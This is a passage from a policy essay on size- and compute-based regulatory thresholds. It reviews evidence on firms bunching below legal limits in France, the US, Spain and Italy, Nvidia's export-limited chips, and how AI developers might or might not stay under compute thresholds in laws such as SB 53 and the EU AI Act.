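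The 2.3% estimate depends heavily on θ. It falls to 0.7% if θ is 0.9 and rises to 5.9% if θ is 0.5. The estimate also varies by industry, from 0.8% in business services to 3.5% in transport. But firms' behaviour over time is consistent with staying small to avoid rules. 12% of firms with 49 employees reported exactly the same number the next year, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52.

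The cost to the economy depends on whether wages can fall. Garicano and colleagues estimate the loss at 1.3% of GDP if wages can fall freely and 3.4% under French conditions, where a high minimum wage and strong unions limit the fall. Unemployment explains much of the difference, with about 140,000 fewer jobs in the French case. Workers lose the most, large firms lose less, and small firms gain because they pay lower wages and avoid the rules.

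Only 0.02 percentage points of the 1.3% loss of GDP come from firms being the wrong size. The rest is the cost of complying, which Garicano and colleagues treat as waste. They reason that staff who valued works councils and the other protections would accept lower pay at firms above the threshold, but pay does not drop there. They acknowledge that the rules may have wider benefits, such as fewer accidents for the health service to treat.

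In *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, Gourio and Roys model the same threshold as a one-off cost the first time a firm reaches 50 employees, plus a continuing payroll tax. If the cost were only one-off, a firm that had paid it would have no reason to return to 49. Garicano and colleagues found that firms that had crossed the threshold in the previous five years still bunched at 49, so at least some of the cost must recur. AI laws impose both kinds of cost. Most of the work on a first safety framework happens once, while Illinois developers will pay for an audit every year.

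### Fewer small inventions

The French rules may also discourage firms from inventing things that would help them grow. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen matched patents to 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. Each firm had 10 to 100 employees when it first appeared in the data. The share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size, then dips just below 50 employees in what they call an "innovation valley". Above the 50-employee threshold, the share rises again, but more slowly.

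Firms near the threshold might patent less for some other reason, so Aghion and colleagues also examined how firms responded to new demand. They recorded which products each exporter initially sold in which countries, then tracked the growth of those markets. A single French firm has little influence on foreign demand for its type of product, so this growth is close to a natural experiment. Firms generally patented more when their markets grew, but the increase was much smaller for those just below 50 employees.

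Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules are equivalent to a 2.6% tax on profit. Total innovation falls by 5.7%, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%, and the loss of welfare equals at least 2.2% of consumption. Most of the lost innovation comes from firms above the threshold, rather than those just below it, because the tax takes part of the reward for innovating. Above the threshold, innovation therefore rises more slowly with firm size. They found no similar change at 50 employees in American or British data, which makes the French rules a more likely cause.

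Nearly all the missing patents are for incremental inventions, judged by later citations and by how new the patent's wording is. An invention that takes a firm from 48 employees to 52 may not be worth the extra duties, while one that takes it to 500 is.

### Smaller firms or smaller headcounts

All these French estimates rely mainly on the number of employees firms report on their tax returns. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) checked that number against the payroll records that employers must file for social security. Payroll records are much harder to falsify, because they list every employee and errors can bring heavy fines. The spike at 49 employees disappeared when the paper recalculated each firm's headcount from these records, using the same definition as the tax return.

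Firms of every size often give the wrong headcount in their tax filings. Only 10% to 20% of firms with 30 to 70 employees reported the number in their payroll records. But the share reporting too few employees jumps from about 50% to 70% at the threshold, according to a shorter brief on the research, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022). Unusually many firms with 50 or 51 employees reported exactly 49, and the pattern continues for firms with more than 70. Careless counting would not produce this pattern, and over-reporting shows nothing similar.

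A firm risks little by declaring a false headcount. The figure generally does not affect the tax the firm owes, so tax inspectors have no reason to check it. The employment rules use a different measure, based on full-time equivalents over many months, which outsiders cannot calculate. A trade union looking for firms that should have a works council therefore has to rely on the published tax figure. So the share of firms with a works council jumps from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reaches 50, but hardly changes when the real number of full-time equivalents reaches 50.

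Even insiders can argue for years about how many employees a firm has. In one dispute over whether a firm owed its staff a share of its profits for 2005, the works council's auditor found that it had 50.31 employees in November 2004, while the employer's auditor found 49.98. France's highest civil court settled the dispute in 2017.

Garicano and colleagues thought cheating was unlikely to explain much, citing fines, prison sentences and an inspectorate with about one officer for every 100 firms with at least ten employees. Askenazy and colleagues reply that, in practice, these penalties do not apply to the headcount on a tax return. France's statistics office distrusted that figure so much that from 2008 it used other sources instead wherever it could.

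Garicano and colleagues also noted that investment per worker rises near the threshold, as if firms were buying machines instead of hiring. Under-reporting could produce the same pattern. A firm with 54 employees that declares 49 appears to invest 10% more per worker than it does.

The two teams still disagree about the larger firms. Garicano and colleagues say their estimates hold up in payroll data because they depend mainly on the downward shift beyond the threshold. Askenazy and colleagues recalculated headcounts to follow the legal definitions more closely, and see neither the spike nor a lasting drop. This is strong evidence against the spike. Their case against the shift is less complete because they did not re-estimate the model, and a shift of 9% would be hard to see on their graphs of firms with 30 to 70 employees.

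### Why under-reporting changes the welfare estimate

Suppose a firm with 55 employees declares 49. In the model, it has given up at least six jobs to avoid the rules, and the lost profit indicates what complying would have cost. But those six people still work there, so the firm has given up nothing. The false report shows only that the manager would rather misreport than comply, which could be true even if complying cost very little.

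The estimate of compliance costs may also be too high. The 1.3% figure assumes that every firm above the threshold obeys the rules and pays for them, but more than half of the firms with about 70 full-time equivalent employees had not filed a report of a works council election, and firms that ignore a duty don't bear its cost.

Some of the cost is also a transfer from owners to staff. Askenazy and colleagues found that yearly profit per employee falls from about €6,400 to €5,300 when the declared headcount reaches 50, or by about €55,000 for the whole firm. Works councils and profit-sharing account for about €40,000 of this. Roughly half of that €40,000 is profit-sharing, a transfer that does not necessarily make the country poorer.

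They do not offer a replacement for the 3.4% figure, but they think the true cost may be smaller. Firms that declared 49 employees grew as fast in the payroll records as firms that declared slightly more than 50. The rules must still bother some managers, or nobody would under-report. A works council takes up managers' time and limits their authority, so they may avoid one even when it would not harm the firm.

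Under-reporting also complicates the evidence on patents, because Aghion and colleagues sorted firms by the same tax headcounts. According to Askenazy and colleagues, firms that under-reported had weaker economic performance up to ten years earlier. Some of the dip in patenting just below 50 employees may therefore reflect which firms under-report. The evidence from export demand uses the same headcounts, but under-reporting affects it less because it compares changes in patenting.

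Bunching below a threshold reduces economic output if firms really stay small, but if they only report that they are small, output is unaffected and the rules fail to protect the people they were written for. An AI developer could likewise train a model above the threshold and report a low estimate of its compute, within the European Commission's 30% margin.

### American companies that borrow to stay below

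A company can also legally get below a threshold without shrinking its operations. Several American disclosure rules depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors. A company can reduce its float by borrowing money to buy back shares.

Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, studied three of these thresholds. The last column gives their estimate of how large the marginal company's float would have been without the rules:

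| Threshold | Years studied | What companies gain by staying below | Marginal company's float without the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 1994–2007 | Simpler disclosure of finances, business and executive pay | $27 million |
| $75 million | 2003–2007 | No outside audit of internal controls; later filing deadlines | $95 million |
| $700 million | 2012–2018 | Concessions for newly listed companies | $838 million |

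Companies bunched below all three thresholds in the years when the rules were in force, but not in other years. They did not bunch at three other values that had no rules attached.

Share prices move every day, so a company cannot aim for a float of exactly $74.9 million. The bulge is spread out, and counting companies just below the threshold would miss some of it. Ewens and colleagues instead draw two curves showing the share of companies with a float below each value, one with the rule and one without. The area A between the curves is roughly a triangle:

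A ≈ f₀ × Δ² ÷ 2, so Δ ≈ √(2A ÷ f₀)

Here f₀ is the share of companies that would normally be in each $1 million of float near the threshold, and Δ is how far the marginal company moved, in millions of dollars. If f₀ were 0.005 and A were 1, Δ would be √400, or $20 million, which is about the distance they found at the $75 million threshold.

Companies just below the thresholds had more debt than those just above and paid more to shareholders through dividends and buybacks. They were also more likely to release bad news in the quarter when the float is measured, but not in the next one. Their investment and total assets did not change noticeably. The marginal company at the $75 million threshold raised its debt ratio by 10.8 percentage points, and Ewens and colleagues used the cost of that extra debt to estimate the cost of the rules.

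A newer version of the paper has revised cost estimates. According to Columbia Business School's account of it, the rules cost companies near the thresholds between 1.2% and 1.8% of their market value, and the median public company 4.3%. These figures subtract any benefits to the company, such as cheaper capital, but not benefits to investors or the wider public. Regulation explains only about 7.3% of the fall in the number of companies going public.

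Most companies that avoided a threshold stayed below it for only a few years. Ewens told the school that a growing company is "going to cross that threshold eventually".

### Spanish firms and the tax inspectors

Spain's tax agency has a special unit that monitors firms reporting more than €6 million in revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that firms bunch just below that figure to avoid closer monitoring. An earlier version, *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*, describes the data as financial statements from nearly every Spanish firm between 1999 and 2007.

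In another early version, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez calculated that the marginal firm reduces its reported revenue by up to 7.5%, from about €6.49 million to €6 million. Reported growth also slows considerably as firms approach the threshold.

There are signs that much of the slowdown in reported growth came from firms underreporting their sales rather than turning customers away. Firms below the threshold also seem to have misreported their spending on materials and labour. Bunching was stronger in industries where sales leave more of a paper trail. Inspectors can check more in those industries, so firms that misreport have more reason to avoid inspection.

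A weakness of the Spanish threshold is that firms report the number that determines how closely inspectors check them. A regulator that examined only AI models reported above a compute threshold would likewise miss any model reported below it because its compute was underestimated.

### Italy's change of slope

Italian firms with more than 15 workers faced stricter rules on dismissal, and a court could order them to take a worker back. Amendola (2014), in *Firm size distribution in Italy and employment protection*, looked at 356,602 firms with 5 to 25 workers and found no spike at 15 like the one in France. Instead, the number of firms fell more steeply with size above the threshold. It falls to about 30% when size doubles below the threshold, and the slope above it corresponds to a fall to about 20%.

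Amendola, a physicist, also ran an algorithm on older data to find the best-fitting pair of straight lines, without giving it the legal threshold. It placed the break near 15 workers each time. Farms, which come under the dismissal rules above five workers, show no clear break at 15. This supports the law as the explanation for the break, although the sample includes only 21,258 farms and their data are scattered.

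Under the Italian rule, a firm that hires a sixteenth worker pays only if it later dismisses someone and loses the case, so it has less reason to stop at exactly 15. Amendola adds that the risk grows with the number of workers a firm might have to dismiss, which would explain why the effect continues well above the threshold. But a steady cost per worker should lower the line without changing its slope, as in the French model. Amendola's data end at 25 workers, so the line may return to its old slope above that size.

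Estimates of the damage vary widely. Amendola calculates that removing the break would raise employment in firms of this size by 3.9% to 5.8%, assuming that firm sizes would otherwise follow a single power law. Fitting a more flexible curve to the same data can raise the figure to 13%. Schivardi and Torrini, who studied hiring around the threshold in 2008, found that firms with close to 15 workers were about 2% less likely to hire, and that removing the effect would raise employment by only 0.5% to 1%. Their method assumes that firms further from the threshold behave normally, so it would miss a cost that affects every firm with more than 15 workers.

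### When bunching is large

Bunching below a threshold is largest when firms control the quantity the law measures, crossing the threshold is expensive, and many firms are close to it.

Firms can stay under a threshold by changing the measured quantity itself or only the number they report. French employers could change the reported number very easily. American companies had to take on debt to lower their float, but this didn't disrupt their business. Ewens and colleagues focused on float at the $700 million threshold partly because gross revenue, which also counts for those concessions, is much harder to manipulate. Similarly, an AI developer chooses the size of a training run in advance, but its sales depend on its customers. California's $500 million revenue test should therefore produce less bunching than its compute test would if both carried the same duties.

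The history of the $700 million threshold shows that companies' response depends on how much they lose by crossing it. From 2007, companies below the threshold had an extra 15 days to file their reports, and they showed no sign of bunching. Bunching appeared after Congress added much more valuable concessions for newly listed companies in 2012. New York's compute threshold resembles the earlier version because it carries no civil penalties on its own.

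The number of firms near a threshold usually falls as the threshold rises. With the French value of β, there are about six times as many firms with 50 to 60 employees as with 500 to 600. A high threshold therefore distorts fewer firms, but it does not weaken the incentive for nearby firms to stay below it. Even a single very large AI developer that cancels an upgrade to stay below a threshold could affect more customers than hundreds of French firms that stop at 49 employees.

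## Do AI companies stay below compute limits?

The best-documented case of an AI company designing a product to fit under a legal limit involves chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of chips used to train large models, and anyone can compare a chip's specifications with the limits. It is much harder to tell whether developers reduce the size of their training runs to stay under compute limits.

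### Nvidia's chips for China

The restrictions began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau wanted to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons design, military planning and surveillance, and it planned to refuse most licence applications. According to eeNews Europe, the rule applied to chips that could both perform 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Transfer speed matters because developers split a large training run across thousands of chips, which have to share results constantly.

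Nvidia's A100 chip exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The company made a slower version for Chinese customers, the A800, which exchanges data at 400 gigabytes per second, according to The Express Tribune. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. Nvidia then made a Chinese version of the more powerful H100, called the H800. A source in the Chinese chip industry told Reuters that the H800 exchanged data at about half the H100's rate, according to Fudzilla.

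Nvidia had strong reasons to act quickly. In August 2022 it expected $400 million in quarterly sales from China, all of which an earlier government ban had put at risk (Fortune, 2023). At that rate, a chip just over the limit could cost Nvidia up to $1.6 billion a year in sales, 160 times the hypothetical AI developer's $10 million compliance bill. Nvidia could also lower the chip's data exchange rate without redesigning the rest of it, much as a French employer could change a declared headcount without dismissing anyone.

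### What changed in 2023

The 2022 rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia had to change just one of them. According to CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, the bureau came to believe that the modified chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. In October 2023 it dropped the exchange rate and based the limits on two other quantities:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

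performance density = total processing performance ÷ square millimetres of advanced logic circuitry

The old limit of 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second corresponds to a total processing performance of 4,800. Under the new rule, a data-centre chip needs a licence if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 and the chip's performance density is at least 5.92. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is about 15,800. A designer starting from that chip would have to cut its processing speed by roughly 70% to get below 4,800.

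The density limit is meant to stop buyers from making up for weaker chips by using more of them. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials thought it would also capture the A800 and H800. The bureau could have lowered the performance limit to 1,600 for every chip, but that would have caught old data-centre chips and gaming chips that it did not want to restrict, whereas density separates new designs from old ones. A chip with a score of 2,000 needs a licence if it has 300 square millimetres of circuitry, which gives a density of 6.7, but not if it has 800, which gives a density of 2.5. A designer can escape the limit by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but the chip is then more expensive to make and usually less energy-efficient.

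The bureau added a lighter notification requirement for somewhat weaker chips. For data-centre chips, it starts at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia responded by designing the H20 for the Chinese market to meet the export limits, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The H20 performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 2,368, just under 2,400.

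Nvidia therefore kept designing to the limit after the rule changed, but its Chinese customers had to accept a much larger cut in performance. The A800's data exchange rate was a third lower than the A100's, while the H20's processing score is only about 15% of the H100's. This is a better result for the government, because processing speed is much closer to what it wanted to restrict.

Both rules measured two quantities, but they combined them differently. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by staying below whichever limit was easier to meet. The 2023 rule uses better measures and requires a licence for any chip that fails either test. AI laws also differ in how they combine measures. California's heavier duties apply only to developers with both a large model and high revenue, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either threshold.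 In Europe, the Commission can designate a model for the extra duties even if it is below the compute threshold.

The broader rule had drawbacks. It required notification for some gaming chips, including Nvidia's RTX 4090, and CSET calls the changes "highly complex". One company or group had already complained that only a few specialists could understand the 2022 version, and that smaller firms might stop legal exports to be safe. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security disagrees but says it simplified the calculations.

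The bureau gave companies so little notice in 2022 because, according to the same document, a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. Europe's AI Act creates a similar incentive to act early by giving models that were on the market before August 2025 two more years to comply. A developer could save money by releasing a model in July instead of September, without changing its training.

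### The chip limits in 2026

The Trump administration stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December it announced that it would let Nvidia sell the much faster H200 there, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect in January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now consider each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, or how fast it reads from memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

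Nvidia would gain little by designing another chip to fit these limits. The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China would fail both conditions. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment, so the government doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's figures.

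A chip below the American limits can still fail to reach China. Quaggin (2026) reported in July that very few H200 chips had arrived, in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under Chinese import licences. Each company had American permission to buy up to about 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

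Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting it. The 2023 rule required licences for chips sold to their foreign subsidiaries, and Quartz (2026) reported new guidance confirming that the requirement still applied. But a Chinese company could legally use chips that someone else owned in another country, a gap CSET pointed out in 2023. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres in Southeast Asia, then sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

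The government acted on this in November 2026, three years after CSET's warning. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than 12 million points of total processing performance.

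That is about 760 H100s. Under the assumptions Jack Clark used to estimate training costs, those chips would take about 190 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than five years to reach 10^26. The rule adds up computing power across data centres that share work over a network, so a data-centre company could stay below the limit at several unconnected sites, but a customer could not easily use those sites together for one large training run. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power these customers use from everyone else's.

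### Looking for bunching among models

AI developers seldom publish their training compute, unlike chip makers, who publish their chips' specifications. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024, around 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP and none was known to exceed 10^26. President Biden's advisers had set the 10^26 threshold above every known model, so the lack of known models above it is not evidence that developers were avoiding it.

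The 22 models that Epoch AI considered probably below 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 would matter most in a test for bunching just below the European threshold, but their compute is the most uncertain. If a developer stopped at 9.75 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the threshold, an estimate with Epoch AI's average error could be 4.4 × 10^24 or 2.1 × 10^25. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP has about a 41% chance of being estimated above the threshold.

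Even if the figures were perfect, there would be too few models for a convincing test. Suppose that without the law 20 models would be within a factor of two of the threshold, ten on each side. If three developers cut their training runs to stay below it, there would be 13 models below and seven above. Chance alone would put 13 or more models below the threshold about 13% of the time. For the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, at least 15 models would have to be below, so half of the ten developers that would otherwise be above the threshold would have to avoid it. The French studies could detect much smaller responses because they had data on millions of firms.

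Better disclosure would reduce the errors, but the numbers would still be small. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, of the companies making reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute. They had to base part of their advice on informal conversations with employees.

A Chinese developer might train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP because the chip restrictions keep it from getting enough chips, even if it has no interest in European law. Developers might also increase compute in large steps between generations, which would leave gaps in the data that regulation did not cause.

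Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train is similarly ambiguous. California's threshold had just come into force, so Anthropic may have been avoiding it. But Anthropic supported the law and said it already followed similar practices, so it had little to gain by staying below the threshold. More efficient training could also have kept the models under it.

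### Compute as a cost

Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment paper on regulating large developers, argued in 2024 that developers have good reason to use less compute even without a law. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he contrasts AI laws with the Dodd-Frank Act, which puts stricter rules on larger American banks. Banks generally want to grow, even though they may dislike those rules. Compute costs money, so a developer will use less of it if it can still get the same model, and a threshold adds to that incentive.

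A developer whose model falls below a compute threshold wasn't necessarily avoiding the law, because developers have other reasons to use less compute. Small developers and universities can't afford more, and small efficiency improvements save even the richest laboratories millions of dollars. Ball points to a model from Cohere, a company that sells AI to businesses, which outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year after GPT-4's release with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters.

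The two explanations predict different patterns. If developers only want to save money, they should use less compute across the whole range, and models should not cluster at 9 × 10^24 FLOP or leave a gap just above the 10^25 threshold. Developers that don't sell in Europe should also cut back. If developers are avoiding the threshold, the cuts should come mainly from those that sell in Europe and had planned a training run slightly above it. Comparing developers that sell in Europe with those that don't would be a better test than counting models below the threshold, if enough companies disclosed how much compute they use.

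Ball acknowledges that the leading developers also want enormous scale. They can use an efficient method to make the same model for less money, or spend the same money on a better model. His argument does not show which they will choose.

### How far a developer would hold back

An example with a simple formula shows when avoiding a threshold would be worthwhile. Suppose that a model trained with C units of compute is worth A ln C to its developer, where A is a constant and ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of compute then adds the same amount of value. If compute costs p per unit, the developer's profit is

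A ln C − pC.

Profit is highest at C = A/p. Let this preferred amount be r times the threshold T, and let K = pT be the cost of a training run exactly at the threshold. Then A = rK, and by stopping at T the developer loses

[A ln(rT) − rK] − [A ln T − K] = K(r ln r − r + 1).

A developer stays at the threshold if it would lose less by limiting its compute than by complying with the regulation. Suppose a run at 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million. A developer that would otherwise use 1.48 × 10^26 FLOP would save $48 million in compute by stopping at 10^26, but its model would be worth about $58 million less. It would lose about $10 million overall, so it would stop at the threshold if complying cost more than that.

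The largest preferred training runs that each compliance cost would hold back, as multiples of the threshold, are:

| Compliance cost | Threshold of 10^25 FLOP, with a $10 million run | Threshold of 10^26 FLOP, with a $100 million run |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| $1 million | 1.48 | 1.14 |
| $10 million | 2.72 | 1.48 |

As with the French firms, a small compliance cost can have a large effect. When r is close to 1, the loss is about K(r − 1)² ÷ 2, so halving the distance between the preferred run and the threshold cuts the loss to about a quarter.

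The same duties distort more decisions at a low compute threshold than at a high one. If compliance costs $10 million, a company could cut its planned compute from 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to a threshold of 10^25, a reduction of about 63%. At a threshold of 10^26, the largest reduction would be about 32%. A law with a low compute threshold can avoid much of this distortion by keeping compliance costs low for companies that cross it, or by applying the expensive duties only to those with high revenue.

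The formula also helps explain why avoidance would be hard to find. If developers' preferred training runs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, about 8.5% of them would fall between 10^26 and 1.48 × 10^26 FLOP. With 12 developers each planning one model, a $10 million compliance cost would therefore lead about one of them to stay below the limit.

A developer that has already crossed the threshold may have even less reason to avoid it again. Much of the cost of a safety framework comes with the first covered model, while California requires only a transparency report for each later one. Companies training their first model of this size have the strongest incentive to stay below the threshold. Some of them would be challengers to the largest developers, so even one company's decision to stay below it could affect competition.

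The result depends on how much extra compute is assumed to be worth. If a model slightly better than a rival's attracts many more customers, the developer loses more by staying below the limit, so a $10 million cost would deter fewer companies. The cost would deter more companies if extra compute brings less benefit than the logarithm implies.

The same assumptions limit Ball's argument. Suppose a new method makes each operation twice as productive. The value of the model becomes

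A ln(2C) = A ln 2 + A ln C.

The added term is the same for every value of C, so the developer's preferred amount of compute does not change, and it gets a better model for the same money. But a business that only needs a model good enough to answer customers' questions could halve its compute and keep the same quality. Ball's point is therefore stronger for companies that want a fixed level of ability as cheaply as possible than for companies trying to build the best model.

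### Capability that the count can miss

A developer can also stay below a threshold without accepting a much weaker model. Pistillo and Villalobos describe several kinds of techniques that make a model more capable than its recorded training compute would suggest. Developers use most of them for ordinary commercial reasons, so using one doesn't by itself show that a developer is trying to avoid the threshold.

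Developers can reuse the compute already spent on an existing model by distilling a larger model into a new one or by starting with an existing model's parameters. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that such methods can reduce training compute by up to about a factor of ten. Enlarging an existing model and continuing its training can save 20% to 76%. If a law counts only the new compute, it may treat two equally capable models differently because one developer had an older model to build on. Large developers benefit most from this because they have more models to reuse.

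*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* (Harned) notes that a company might keep a very large model out of Europe and sell only a smaller model distilled from it there. The paper adds that this plan might fail, because the AI Act also lets regulators judge a model by its capabilities.

Compute limits are also harder to apply when models are combined. Harned describes a system that passed answers among six openly available models, each trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o on one benchmark. It is unclear whether a compute law would treat that system as one model. Ball cites a method from the Japanese company Sakana AI that merges the parameters of existing models with very little new training.

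Developers can substitute inference compute for training compute without changing the model, by letting it reason for longer or by having it produce several answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, inference can replace a larger increase in training compute, but this takes even more inference compute.

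Using more inference to make up for less training is expensive for a popular product. Suppose a developer saves $99 million by training a model with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26. If an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent, using 100 times as much inference raises the cost to ten cents, and the developer will have spent its saving after a billion answers. A service that answers ten million questions a day would reach that number in 100 days. With 1,000 times as much inference, the saving would last about ten days.

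The substitution makes more sense when a model has few users and each answer is valuable. A laboratory using a model for its own research might be willing to spend $1,000 on one difficult problem, and so might a criminal group planning a serious attack. A training threshold can therefore miss the uses that worry regulators most, even if it covers most popular chatbots.

### Definitions meant to close the gaps

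California's SB 53 counts the compute used for later modifications, so a developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it twice, using 6 × 10^24 operations each time, crosses the threshold with a total of 1.02 × 10^26. It was unclear whether fine-tuning counted under President Biden's 2023 order.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning under that order only when it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. They had found a measurable improvement of about 2% once fine-tuning reached 14.4% of that compute. Their rule would spare developers from recording minor changes, but it would create another threshold to stay below. California has no such minimum, so splitting a large modification into several small ones does not lower the total compute counted.

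The California definition is less clear when one company modifies another company's model. If the modifier had to count the compute used in the original training, a small company that made minor changes to a very large model could become a frontier developer. The essay *More on SB 53* reads the law as exempting companies that license and customise a model. That reading protects small businesses, but it doesn't settle how much a company can change a model before the company should have its own duties.

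Under the European Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that limit is 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission's guidelines let it use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

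This is easy to apply, but it favours companies that modify very large models. A company could add 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP to a model that took 6 × 10^25 without becoming a provider, although a new model trained with that much added compute alone would be presumed to pose systemic risk. If the original model took 10^24 FLOP, the company would become a provider after adding about 3.3 × 10^23. The original provider still has its duties in both cases, but it may not know about the changes. Two companies could also modify a model in turn, each using 25% of the original compute, and neither would become a provider unless the Commission added their compute together.

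The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled version cost more than $5 million. A later amendment replaced this definition with California's, which has no distillation clause. A company can now distil a frontier model and remain exempt, as long as the compute that counts towards its own model stays below 10^26 operations.

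The dropped clause would also have left a large gap. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final run for DeepSeek's distilled Llama model cost less than $1,000, far below the clause's $5 million minimum. Distillation is useful because it is cheap, so a minimum cost exempts many of the models such a clause is meant to cover. Without a minimum, however, the law could apply to students and small businesses.

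Pistillo and Villalobos suggest adjusting a model's compute count to include the compute saved by reusing a larger model. If the full tenfold saving applied, regulators would treat a model trained this way with 3 × 10^24 FLOP as equivalent to one trained with 3 × 10^25. But the saving varies, and if a developer's method saved only half the compute, a tenfold adjustment would greatly overstate the model's capability. The Commission instead counts the compute used to generate private training data from the larger model. A developer can calculate this from its own records, but it leaves out most of the larger model's value.

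None of these definitions count inference compute, and Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that emerging British measures leave it out too. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to consider it, but a model's total inference compute would mostly measure its popularity. A model that answers a billion easy questions uses a great deal of compute without becoming more capable, and its developer cannot know the total before release. The most compute a model can use on a single task would be more informative. Developers control that limit and could report it, though some users of open-weight models could change it.

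## How a fixed threshold's coverage changes over time

A fixed threshold covers a different group of companies each year, even if nobody tries to avoid it. As developers spend more on each training run, more models cross a compute threshold, including models from companies far behind the leaders. Developers also learn to train more efficiently, so a new model can match the ones a law originally covered and still fall below the law's threshold.

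### A worked example

Suppose that a law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP in a year when the leading developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and that a smaller competitor always uses 1% as much compute as the leader. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year. It cites estimates of annual efficiency gains from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, and this example uses threefold, which is near the middle on a logarithmic scale.

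| Years after the law starts | Leader's training run (FLOP) | Competitor's training run (FLOP) | Compute needed to match a 10^26 FLOP model from year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 9.2 × 10^26 | 9.2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 4.2 × 10^27 | 4.2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

By year 3 the law covers the competitor, even though its gap to the leader has not changed. Another company can by then match a model that was at the threshold in year 0 using only 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which leaves that company exempt. That figure would be 1.7 × 10^25 under the slowest estimate of efficiency gains and 6.7 × 10^23 under the fastest, both well below the threshold.

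The Center for Data Innovation counts both changes as failures, and calls the broader coverage a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. But the competitor has become more efficient too. If its methods are 27 times as efficient as those of year 0, its model is equivalent to one trained in year 0 with about 5.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 26 times what the leader used then. A law meant only for the most advanced models should probably stop covering this company, but a law meant for all models above some level of danger should still cover it, and the small model that is no longer covered is a bigger problem for that law.

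A relative threshold, set at a tenth of the leader's compute, would exempt the competitor in year 3. It would also exempt models far more capable than any that existed when the law took effect.

### Forecasts of the number of models

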